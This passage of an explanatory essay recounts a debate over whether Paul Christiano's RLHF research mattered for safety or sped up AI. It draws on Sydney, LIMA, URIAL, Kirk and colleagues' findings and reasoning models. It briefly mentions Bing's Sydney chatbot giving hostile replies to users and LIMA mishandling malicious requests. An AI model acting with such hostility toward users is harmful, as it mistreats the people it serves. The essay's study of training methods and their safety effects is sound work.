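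The critic's example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If that was right, he wrote, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Whether or not it was, another commenter made the fair point that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

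Later research partly supports both Christiano and the critic. LIMA did at least as well as text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and the URIAL prompt matched fine-tuned models without any training. Both results support Christiano's claim that cheaper methods could have produced an appealing assistant. But LIMA mishandled four of ten malicious requests, and Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF copes better than SFT with unfamiliar prompts. A service as large as ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, gets many malicious requests and unfamiliar prompts. The critic's claim about control therefore looks stronger than his claim that RLHF accounted for nearly the whole difference.

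Other critics argued that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if somebody else would have done it anyway, and sped up AI if nobody would have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters even if it was going to happen, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits and does not cancel them. He said John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done the work regardless. One critic was unconvinced, because he thought Schulman cared about safety and might have listened to the argument against it. Christiano did concede that much of the follow-up research, such as the work on debate, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have waited for those models and spent the time on something else.

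One commenter objected to the method itself, preferring models that imitate human text because their outputs stay close to what people might write, while a model that pursues a reward can move far away from it. Christiano agreed that training reduces variety and that making the outputs more random does not restore it. Yue and colleagues later found the same for verifiable rewards. But Christiano thought that most of the changes the commenter disliked came from supervised fine-tuning, and he saw no important safety property that a model loses by imitating human demonstrators instead of the internet.

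The exchange took place before reasoning models, which may matter more to the question than ChatGPT does. Yue and colleagues attribute the leap in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers run it with PPO and related algorithms, which RLHF had made familiar for language models. It is hard to say how much later reasoning models would have arrived without RLHF. A critic could count this link against RLHF research, but OpenAI's researchers had developed PPO on robots and games, and a reward for correct answers requires no annotators.
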